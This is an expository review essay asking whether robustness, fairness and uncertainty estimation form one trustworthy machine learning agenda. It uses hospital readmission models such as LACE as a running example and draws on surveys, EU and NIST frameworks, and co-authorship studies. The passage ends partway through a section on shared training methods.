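# Whether robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation form one trustworthy machine learning agenda

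## What robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation each ask of a model

Trustworthy machine learning refers to research on what a predictive model should offer besides accuracy. A machine learning model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns information about a new case into a prediction. Robustness research aims for models that keep working when the data change. Fairness research aims for models that do not wrong people because of their race, sex or age. Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a measure of how far to rely on it. Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, observed that researchers were starting to treat aims of this kind as a common theme, although it was not obvious which of them trade off and which improve together. This is hard to determine partly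 because each of the three terms covers several measures, which can give conflicting results.

Hospital readmission is a convenient example. Since 2012 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has fined hospitals where too many patients come back within 30 days of discharge, so hospitals try to predict who will return. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes the typical use, in which a hospital scores patients as they leave and concentrates discharge planning and follow-up care on those at high risk. One common score is the LACE index, which adds points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's other illnesses) and recent emergency visits. Scores run from 1 to 19, and the usual threshold for high risk is 10.

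### What an average hides

Most models come out of the same recipe. Let x stand for a patient's record and y for the outcome, 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction f(x) is when the truth is y. Training searches for the rule f with the lowest average loss over n past patients:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average estimates the expected loss over the population the patients came from. LACE is a simplified form of logistic regression, which fits predicted probabilities this way.

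*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied the LACE readmission index to 1.9 million hospital discharges in Maryland. LACE was wrong on 19% of discharges overall, but it missed 69% of the patients who came back. Only 11.3% of discharges led to an unplanned return, so the overall error rate mostly reflects patients who did not return. A rule that flagged nobody would have had a lower error rate than LACE, 11.3%, but would have been of no use to the hospital.

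A loss function that penalizes a missed return more than a false alarm can fix that fault, but it leaves other questions open. The 19% figure covers only Maryland from 2016 to 2019. It does not show which patients the errors affect, and a nurse cannot use it to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

### Robustness

Statisticians model the data as draws from a probability distribution P over records and outcomes. They split P into two factors, P(x), the mix of patients, and P(y | x), the chance of return for a patient with a given record. Under distribution shift, the model receives data from a different distribution Q. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing (2021)* classifies shifts by which factor changes.

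In covariate shift, P(x) becomes Q(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward will see more old patients, but an 80-year-old with a given record is as likely to return as before. A model that predicted the correct probability for every kind of patient would need no change. Real models are accurate mainly on the kinds of cases that were common in their training data, and covariate shift can make the rare kinds more common.

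In concept shift, the reverse case, P(y | x) changes. If the hospital starts phoning every heart patient during their first week at home, the same record now carries a lower risk, and even a model that was perfect last year is wrong this year. Two other types of shift often appear alongside these. In label shift, the share of patients who return changes, but those who return look the same as before, and so do those who don't. In sub-population shift, the proportions of different groups in the population change. LACE erred on 18% of White and 22% of Black patients in Maryland, so its overall error would differ between two hospitals that serve these groups in different proportions, even if nothing else differed.

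The standard measure is out-of-distribution error, the average loss on data from Q, usually compared with in-distribution error. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, define the shift gap as accuracy on the new source minus accuracy on the old, both measured on cases the model did not see in training. On one of their 15 tasks, predicting the readmission of diabetic patients, a well-tuned model lost 5.94 percentage points of accuracy when the source of admission changed. They picked tasks that showed a gap, so this result doesn't show how often gaps occur. They also found that gaps correlate with changes in how common the outcome is, and they say that nearly all real shifts mix covariate, label and concept shift in unknown proportions.

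In *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk*, Matheny, Ricket and colleagues (2021) trained models on heart attack patients at Vanderbilt in Tennessee and tested them at Dartmouth in New Hampshire. They measured ranking by the AUROC, the probability that a readmitted patient had a higher risk score than one who was not readmitted (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC of the model that did best at Vanderbilt fell from 0.704 there to 0.606 at Dartmouth, with wide margins of error on both figures. The readmission rate was 15.1% at Vanderbilt and 10.2% at Dartmouth. Differences in patients, care and record-keeping could all have contributed to the drop, even though the team had put both hospitals' records into a common format.

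LACE itself, which researchers built using data from patients in Ontario, transferred better to new locations. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.68 in both Maryland and Florida. A model can therefore have a small performance gap between locations and still perform only modestly in all of them.

Shifts also occur over time, and they can be hard to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed an extended version of LACE in live use at Vanderbilt from January 2018 to March 2022, comparing the number of readmissions each month with the number predicted. The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, but seemed to drift down in the last year. The model might have been becoming outdated, or the hospital might have been getting better at keeping patients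 well.

A robustness requirement has to say which changes it covers. No rule can cope with all of them: if P(y | x) simply reversed, so that the safest patients became the riskiest, whatever worked before would now fail. A common formal version names a set of distributions and asks for low loss on the worst member:

minimise over f the maximum, over Q in the set, of the expected loss under Q

For the readmission model, the set might contain every hospital in the state, or the next five years at one of them. The study of such problems began in statistics. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions (2025)* traces covariate shift to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. He studied how to correct for it by giving more weight to training cases of the kind common in the new population. Machine learning researchers later studied the problem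 as domain adaptation, which means adapting a model from one source of data to another.

### Fairness

Fairness criteria introduce a protected attribute A, such as race, and most compare groups. The figures below are for LACE in Maryland. The first five rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Returned within 30 days (base rate) | 11.1% | 12.8% |
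| Flagged as high risk | 12.9% | 18.6% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 18% | 22% |
| Of those who returned, not flagged (false-negative rate) | 72% | 63% |
| Of those who did not return, flagged (false-positive rate) | 11% | 16% |
| Of those flagged, returned | about 24% | about 25% |
| Of those not flagged, returned | about 9% | about 10% |

Demographic parity looks only at the second row. Writing Ŷ = 1 for "flagged", it requires

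P(Ŷ = 1 | A = White) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Black)

LACE fails demographic parity because it flags White patients at 0.69 times the rate of Black patients, below the four-fifths ratio that US lawyers use as a rule of thumb for discrimination. Whether this gap harms anyone depends on what a flag leads to. Here it leads to extra care, so the gap disadvantages White patients. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A model that flagged exactly the Maryland patients who were later readmitted would flag 11.1% of one group and 12.8% of the other, so it would fail. Wang and colleagues also think demographic parity is not meaningful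 for an outcome as unevenly distributed as readmission.

Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds instead, which conditions on what actually happened:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = White, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Black, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that race make no difference to a patient's chance of being flagged, both among patients who will return and among those who will not. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only among people with the outcome y = 1, which the definition takes to be the desirable one, such as repaying a loan. LACE fails both conditions of equalized odds, though Wang and colleagues found that the difference in false negatives was not statistically significant (P = .41).

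Calibration within groups starts from the prediction and looks forward. If f(x) is a predicted probability, then

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = v, A = a) = v, for every value v and every group a

Calibration within groups requires that 20% of the White patients given a 20% risk return, and likewise for Black patients. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why this counts as fairness. Without it, a doctor has a reason to treat two patients with the same score differently by race. LACE gives points rather than probabilities, but the last two rows of the table are a rough counterpart, and they show that a flag means about the same thing for both groups. So LACE looks nearly fair by this standard and plainly unfair by another, on the same patients. The paper proves that, outside special cases, no score can satisfy both calibration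 within groups and its version of equal error rates.

A model can be well calibrated on average in each group and still be much worse at ranking patients by risk in one of them. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction (2020)* reports a readmission model with an AUROC of 0.80 in the best-served racial category and 0.66 among Black patients, though the study's baseline models tended to have low calibration error in every group.

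Individual fairness drops the groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, ask that similar people receive similar treatment. They suppose a measure d(x, x′) between 0 and 1 of how different two people are for the task at hand, let the decision rule M assign each person a probability of each outcome, and require

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two patients differ by 0.1, their chances of a flag may differ by at most ten percentage points. The threshold in LACE breaks this outright. A patient with 9 points has no chance of a flag and a patient with 10 is certain of one, however alike they are otherwise. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be partly random, with a chance that rises smoothly. The harder matter is where d comes from. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil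 rights organisation propose it, and concede that in practice it would be society's best approximation.

These fairness criteria all constrain who gets which errors or decisions, but none of them requires the errors to be few. A rule that flags nobody satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and individual fairness at once. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) describes a model built on admissions to one Boston hospital. Its false-negative rates differed by no more than 3.4 percentage points between groups within any of the four attributes checked, well inside the chosen tolerance of ten, yet it missed close to 39% of returning patients in nearly every group.

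Errors in Y also carry over to the group criteria that condition on it. Wang and colleagues doubt that the higher false-positive rate among Black patients means the model makes more mistakes about them. Those patients were sicker on average, and some may have needed a hospital bed without seeking or obtaining one. Because the data record admissions rather than need, flagging these patients would count as an error. A hospital that responded by flagging fewer Black patients would take care away from people who already received too little.

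Research on fairness began in law and social science, before machine learning took it up. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) starts with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to question the fairness of school and employment tests. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, then called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group, an idea close to calibration within groups. Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, and equalized odds had appeared by 1976. The research then dwindled, with many criteria proposed but no agreed way to choose among them.

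### Uncertainty estimation

Calibration returns here without the groups: among patients given probability v, a share v should return. To measure how far a model falls short, analysts sort patients into bins by predicted risk and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (share of patients in the bin) × |share of the bin who returned − average predicted risk in the bin|

with the sum running over bins. A low value is cheap to get. Giving every Maryland patient a risk of 11.3% would yield an error of zero and no help in deciding whom to telephone. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, make the general point that calibration is separate from accuracy, which is why analysts also use measures that mix the two. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. Adisa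 reports 0.146 for the best-calibrated of three models and calls its probabilities well calibrated. But the readmission rate in those test data was 18.06%, and giving that one figure to every patient would score 0.148. The model with the highest AUROC scored 0.217, a good deal worse than the constant.

A model can also express its uncertainty as a set of answers. For readmission, the set can contain "will return", "will not return", both or neither. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model that outputs probabilities. *CRC-TrustBench*, a benchmark for predicting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, uses a common version. The analyst sets aside some patients with known outcomes and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so less expected outcomes score higher.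 For 90% coverage, the analyst then finds the cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size. A new patient's set includes every outcome whose score is within the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85, an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included. A patient with a 5% risk of readmission gets the set "will not return", and a patient with a 30% risk gets both answers, which means that neither outcome can be ruled out at this cut-off.

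*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* states that the true answer is guaranteed to fall in the set with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user picks, provided only that the data are exchangeable. Exchangeable roughly means that the new patients could have been shuffled among the old ones without anyone noticing. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. But it holds only on average, which is again misleading. Giving every patient the set "will not return" would have covered 88.7% of Maryland discharges but none of the readmissions.

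Selective prediction uses a model's uncertainty to decide when to withhold a prediction. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students at risk of withdrawing from courses, defines confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability. It ranks cases by confidence, accepts predictions for a chosen share at the top, and reports the error rate on that share. The rest would go to a person. In one of the Vanderbilt readmission models that Matheny and colleagues tested, fewer than one patient in a hundred had a predicted risk above 50%. Below 50%, confidence falls as risk rises, so this method would send mostly the highest-risk patients to a clinician. That may suit the hospital, but the low error rate on the accepted cases would then come from patients who were unlikely to be readmitted.

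These measures all describe how much uncertainty there is, but uncertainty also differs by source. Bhatt and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which arises from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which arises from lack of knowledge. As an example of aleatoric uncertainty, two patients may leave hospital with identical records and only one may fall on the stairs. More records of the same kind would not help to tell them apart, though a new kind of information, such as whether anyone else is at home, might. Epistemic uncertainty is high for a patient whose rare disease hardly appears in the training data, and more cases of that disease would reduce it.

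A single probability cannot show the difference. One way to expose it is to train several models on the same task in slightly different ways. If ten models all give a patient a 50% risk, the uncertainty is noise as far as they can show. If five say 5% and five say 95%, the average is again 50%, but the models disagree because the data did not settle which of them was right. Bayesian methods do the same with a weighted average over all the settings w of a model's parameters,

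p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

where p(w | data) is the plausibility of each setting after seeing the data. For large neural networks nobody can compute this integral exactly, and researchers use approximations.

Uncertainty estimation comes from forecasting and Bayesian statistics. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 to check weather forecasts stated as probabilities, and in the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal, among others, developed Bayesian treatments of neural networks. For the readmission model, uncertainty estimation requires that 20% of patients given a 20% risk are readmitted, that prediction sets contain the true outcome at the stated rate, and that staff can see when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

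### Five tests of unity

The claim that robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation form "one agenda" could mean at least five things, and accepting it in one sense does not require accepting it in the others.

The first is a shared goal, meaning a single purpose that explains why anyone should want all three properties and is specific enough to exclude some others. "Making models better" is too broad because it also covers speed and low cost. A hospital might want follow-up calls to reach the right patients, or to treat its patients justly, or to avoid fines, and these goals may call for different criteria.

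A shared formal condition would be one mathematical statement from which the usual definitions of robustness, fairness and good uncertainty estimates follow, perhaps under added assumptions. Its value depends on how much of each property it captures and how strong those assumptions are. Similar formulas alone don't establish such a condition, since averages and conditional probabilities appear throughout statistics.

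Methods need a separate test, because two fields can use the same algorithm for unrelated ends, as engineers and bankers both use linear algebra. To pass, a training procedure developed for one property should work for another with little more than a change of inputs, such as using racial groups in place of hospitals.

Improving one property of a model may improve the others, leave them unchanged or make them worse, and which of these happens is an empirical question. The comparison needs care because a more accurate model may look better on every property. When Wang and colleagues retrained a Medicare readmission model on Maryland data, its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.74 and the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White patients shrank from 11 percentage points to 4. Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the narrower gap. To show a real link, a study would need to find that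 one property changes with another when accuracy is held fixed, or when the intervention targets only one of them.

Finally, robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation may share a research community. We can check whether the same researchers publish on all three, cite each other's work across topics, attend the same conferences and test their models on the same benchmarks. Researchers can form a community around problems that have no deep connection, and problems with the same mathematical core can be studied by people who have never met.

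## How surveys, official frameworks and researchers divide the area

Most surveys of trustworthy machine learning begin with a list of properties that a system should have. Across seven surveys and textbooks from 2021 to 2025, robustness appears every time, fairness usually, and uncertainty estimation rarely. Such lists are weak evidence of how the properties relate, since an author can list unrelated properties together. But they show what researchers think belongs under the label, and the reasons given for including each property help us judge whether the three share a goal.

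### What the surveys include

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, review six dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. They define trustworthy AI as systems that bring people benefits "with no threat or risk of harm". Many more dimensions would fit that definition, so they also select by how much research there is to review. For example, they leave out human agency and oversight, which they consider just as important but too new to have much computational research. They also give uncertainty estimation no heading, which newness can't explain because research on it is decades old.

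Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in another survey called *Trustworthy AI*, list eight aspects. They discuss distribution shift under both robustness and generalization (the ability to predict unseen cases), and acknowledge the overlap.

In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) cover robustness to changed data, adversarial robustness, interpretability and fairness. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model err. They report that methods from these four areas have converged, and fit those methods into one causal framework. But they picked the four topics partly for "their internal connections", so the convergence is not good evidence that the wider area is unified.

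Two more recent surveys concentrate on evaluation. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 183 publications to describe how to establish and test six requirements. *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) collects existing evaluation frameworks, extracts their shared dimensions, and looks for quantitative measures of each.

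The remaining two works focus more closely on machine learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts with defects in the data, such as wrong labels and rare classes, then covers privacy, security and large pretrained models. An earlier textbook with the same main title (2023) has four topics: out-of-distribution generalization, explainability, uncertainty and evaluation.

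| | Robustness to shift | Adversarial robustness | Fairness | Uncertainty | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | Part of safety and robustness | Part of safety and robustness, and prominent there | Own heading | No heading | Explainability, privacy, accountability, environment |
| Li and colleagues | Part of robustness and of generalization | Part of robustness | Own heading | No heading | Explainability, transparency, reproducibility, privacy, accountability |
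| Liu and colleagues (2023) | Own heading | Own heading | Own heading | No heading | Interpretability |
| *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (textbook) | Own heading | No heading | Called a core topic, but left out | Own heading | Explainability, evaluation |
| Kowald and colleagues | Part of robustness and accuracy | Attacks come under privacy and security | Own heading | No heading | Human oversight, transparency, accountability |
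| Kemmerzell and colleagues | Abstract names robustness in general | Not singled out in the abstract | Named in the abstract | Not named in the abstract | Privacy, transparency |
| Han and colleagues | Part of data-centric learning | Part of data-centric learning | Not in the abstract or chapter titles | Not in the abstract or chapter titles | Noisy labels, rare classes, privacy, foundation models |

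Of the seven, only the textbook clearly gives uncertainty its own heading. Five do not, and the abstract by Kemmerzell and colleagues is unclear on this point. A survey without such a heading may still mention uncertainty, but it does not treat uncertainty as one of the main parts of the subject.

Robustness and fairness appear together in five of the seven. The textbook instead pairs robustness with uncertainty, and it leaves out fairness while calling it a core part of trustworthy machine learning. None of the seven gives all three properties a main heading, with the possible exception of Kemmerzell and colleagues, whose full list could be longer. The three-part agenda is therefore not a standard assumption in these surveys, which pair robustness with either fairness or uncertainty.

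When uncertainty is placed within a larger category, that category varies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by topic, and one of its categories for the ethics papers is "Robustness, Reliability, Uncertainty Estimation", which treats uncertainty as an aspect of dependable performance. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how papers at two AI ethics conferences use the concept of trustworthiness. The 2025 preprint of that review puts a study about systems that express uncertainty under transparency. Bhatt and colleagues had argued for that placement in the title of an earlier paper.

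Both placements make sense for the readmission model. Calibration is part of the model's performance, and an analyst can check it without telling anyone on the ward. Showing nurses when the model is unsure about a patient is a matter of disclosure, which a hospital could neglect even if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### Different reasons for robustness and fairness

Several of these surveys group their items by kind, and each of those puts robustness and fairness in different groups. Liu and colleagues (2021) distinguish technical, user and social perspectives. They include accuracy, robustness and explainability among the technical expectations, and fairness, obeying the law and limiting pollution among the social ones. Similarly, Li and colleagues count robustness and generalization among the technical requirements, and fairness, privacy and accountability among the ethical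 ones.

Kowald and colleagues start from four principles on which, they say, the guidelines in this area agree: respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and prevention of harm. They derive their fairness requirement from the principle of fairness and their robustness requirement from the prevention of harm. Their example for robustness is the Uber test car that failed to detect a pedestrian in 2018 and killed her. On this account, a hospital's reason for wanting a readmission model that still works next year is different from its reason for wanting one that treats Black and White patients alike, and someone could accept either reason without accepting the other.

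That counts against a shared goal. Preventing harm is too broad a purpose to distinguish robustness, fairness and uncertainty as a group. It could cover fairness as well, because an unfair model also harms people, but it would equally cover privacy, pollution and dangerous machinery. Liu and colleagues (2021) say that the properties in their three perspectives "complement and reinforce each other", but properties could interact in this way even if people want them for unrelated reasons.

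The surveys themselves report that the parts of trustworthiness sometimes conflict. Liu and colleagues (2021) report that robust neural networks tend to be easier to interpret, but that defending a model against adversarial inputs can make it easier for an attacker to work out whose records were in the training data. Li and colleagues warn that pursuing fairness may reduce accuracy and robustness for some groups. They conclude that improving each aspect separately and then combining the results does not guarantee a more trustworthy system, and they call for joint optimization. The need to manage these conflicts is a sound practical reason to study the parts together, and a survey can present them as one subject on that basis, but this is a weaker kind of unity than a common goal or method.

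### Official frameworks

Much of the agreement between surveys has a common source. In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, built on the four principles that Kowald and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues (2021) cite the same guidelines as the starting point for their dimensions. Two surveys may therefore both list robustness and fairness because this one group did.

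The guidelines set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Two of these correspond to robustness and fairness, but both are broader than machine learning researchers' definitions. The fairness requirement includes accessibility for disabled people and consultation with the people the system affects, so a model could satisfy equalized odds and still not meet it. The robustness requirement covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility. It also covers distribution shift under reliability, which means that a system should work properly in a range of situations.

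Uncertainty is a minor part of the robustness requirement. Under accuracy, the experts ask that a system that cannot avoid errors be able to indicate how likely they are. In its 2020 self-assessment checklist, the group also asks whether an organisation has a procedure for handling results with a low confidence score. A hospital that sent such cases to a clinician would be practising selective prediction, though the checklist does not use the term.

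The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of this into binding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 covers robustness, along with accuracy and cybersecurity. Fairness has no article of its own among the technical requirements and is covered mainly by Article 10, which requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The two topics overlap once, in Article 15, which also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

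None of these articles mentions calibration or uncertainty estimates. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and to help users interpret its output. The duty to help users interpret output might cover uncertainty about single cases, but the duty to state accuracy would not, since it concerns only average performance.

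The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Robustness falls under the first, "valid and reliable", which NIST presents as the base for the others. Fairness is a separate characteristic, "fair with harmful bias managed". The other five cover safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability; and privacy.

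In its advice on testing, the NIST framework calls for measures of uncertainty alongside performance results. For example, a hospital would report a margin of error with the AUROC of a readmission model. This margin measures uncertainty about the model's average performance rather than its prediction for one patient, so it differs from calibration or a prediction set. Like Li and colleagues, NIST expects trade-offs between the characteristics and says that dealing with them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

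In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The request does not name fairness or harmful bias, so its effect on fairness depends on how broadly NIST applies it. A narrow edit would mostly affect a passage that asks organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion when staffing their AI risk work, but a broad one could change the fairness characteristic itself, because version 1.0 explains fairness partly in terms of equality and equity. Neither edit would change the framework's treatment of robustness or its advice about measures of uncertainty, which suggests that political support for fairness can weaken without a similar loss of support for robustness.

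Governments and researchers also emphasise different things. A 2024 comparison by Toney and colleagues, cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, found that policy documents and research papers on trustworthy AI differ in how often they use the relevant terms. An official list is therefore a poor guide to what researchers do under the label "trustworthy AI".

### Who works with whom

Counts of joint authorship are the most direct evidence about the research community, though the available counts divide the field differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared AI safety, which they associate with technical guarantees, control of AI systems and catastrophic risk, with AI ethics, which they associate with fairness, accountability and present harms. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for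 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. By this measure, 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics, and 9.5% mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links join authors on the same side of the divide. The figure would be about half if the labels had no influence on who works with whom.

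The same paper classes 51% of these repeat authors as mixed, which seems inconsistent with such a sharp split until one looks at the calculation. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and the matching figure for ethics is 68.2%. If there were 100 links within safety, the first percentage would imply 36 links across the divide, and the second would then imply 77 within ethics. Of those 213 links, 177 would stay on one side, which gives the reported 83.1% without a separate class of mixed authors. The same method reproduces the overall percentage for the network of papers. The calculation must therefore either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. The 83.1% figure may describe the specialists well, but it doesn't show that about half of the repeat authors had published on both safety and ethics.

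The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. In the results section, however, the figure is for authors, the best-connected 5% of whom lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels in the network, the figure was 86.4%. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. A few very prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever the labels, so the concentration of "bridges" is little evidence for or against a divide.

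Another of their measures suggests a mild separation. In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close, so an ethics researcher in this network is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher.

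The study's keywords limit how far this applies to robustness and fairness. The safety list includes "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness", while the ethics list includes "trustworthy AI" and terms for fairness and bias. But the safety list also covers jailbreaking, power-seeking and existential risk, so a split between safety and ethics could exist even if everyone who studied distribution shift also studied fairness. Neither list has a term for uncertainty estimation or calibration, so the study cannot show whether researchers on uncertainty form a separate group. It also leaves out much ordinary robustness research, since a paper on transferring a model between hospitals, for example, might not count as AI safety.

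Interpretability is a safety keyword and transparency is an ethics keyword, so a paper about understanding a model's decisions could be classified as mixed just because it uses both words. Some of the 51% may therefore reflect word choice rather than work that combines safety and ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than their authors. They took ethics papers from two conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), and safety papers from an existing collection, which they extended with work from 35 laboratories and research groups and from individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the concerns of both, and they checked a sample. They found that 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Only 59 papers both engaged with the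 other field and integrated its concerns, which they call critical bridging. None of the 59 was about robustness and adversarial resilience, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

The scoring rules produce part of this apparent separation between robustness and fairness researchers. The language model was instructed not to count using the other field's concepts or methods as engagement. Under the same instructions, a technical paper that combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique integrates the fields only if it treats these as the concerns of each field and connects them. Showing that poor robustness leads to discrimination "is not enough by itself". A study of whether a readmission model stays fair at a new hospital would therefore count as disengaged if it did not refer to the debate between safety and ethics. The finding is that technical research rarely takes part in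 that debate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's topic map is more informative about shared problems. Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, the former for loss of performance and the latter for loss of fairness. The overlap is small, however. The category for fairness that reverses under shifts or outliers has about 30 entries, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. The two fields' texts have also become more similar over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

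Research on bias is itself divided, more by application than by neighbouring properties such as robustness. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on AI bias and assigned each to one of five domains. General fairness and bias mitigation was the largest, with 319 papers, followed by language models, health, recommender systems and graph-based methods. No domain covers robustness or uncertainty. Papers that link fairness to either may be in the general category, but there were evidently too few to form a separate domain. Researchers in the United States were first authors on 58% of the papers in the general category, so the definitions of fairness that other fields borrow come from a rather narrow community.

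Mehrotra and colleagues studied what "trustworthiness" means to people in AI ethics. They searched the AIES and FAccT proceedings for the word and found it in 241 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 1,775 papers from the same two conferences over nearly the same years, so roughly one paper in seven uses the word, and most fairness research at its main venues does not.

Screening left 43 papers that treated trustworthiness as part of their contribution and measured it or made it concrete in some way. The preprint reports how many of them mention each dimension that an international standard associates with trustworthiness. Transparency appears in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness in four and reliability in three. The low count for robustness reflects the choice of conferences, since Mehrotra and colleagues themselves describe computer science as preoccupied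 with robustness, generalization and interpretability. It still shows that the two groups mean different things by "trustworthy".

The preprint also groups the papers' ideas of trustworthiness into seven themes. Expressing uncertainty falls under transparency, fairness under ethical considerations, and robustness under justified reliance on a system. Mehrotra and colleagues see a tension between transparency and justified reliance. Some researchers think a system earns trust by being open to inspection, and others think it does so by working reliably, however opaque it is. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is a contested idea and not a single construct.

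There are also signs of cooperation. A new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, combines the two fields in its name and meetings, although Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks. Smaller events have dealt more directly with the three properties, but each paired robustness with one of the other two, as most of the surveys do. The machine learning conference ICML hosted workshops on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021. At the NeurIPS conference, a 2020 tutorial covered uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution robustness, and a 2021 workshop approached algorithmic fairness through causality and robustness.

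## The case for unity from shared training methods

Robustness and fairness researchers often train models in the same way. A robustness researcher with records from several hospitals labels each record with its hospital, and a fairness researcher labels it with the patient's race. Both then try to train a model whose behaviour varies little with the label. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, wrote e for either kind of label and found that many methods in the two fields control the same statistic across the values of e. (Domain generalization is the part of robustness research that trains on several environments in order to do well in a new one.)

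One of their examples concerns diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images at a hospital that serves two populations. At first, most patients from one population are sick and most from the other are well, so a classifier can score well by detecting an incidental trace of the patient's population in the image. If the epidemic moves to the other population, the classifier does worse than chance, and its mistakes differ by group. A robustness researcher would call this a failure under distribution shift, and a fairness researcher might call it discrimination. Training the model to ignore the trace would address both complaints.

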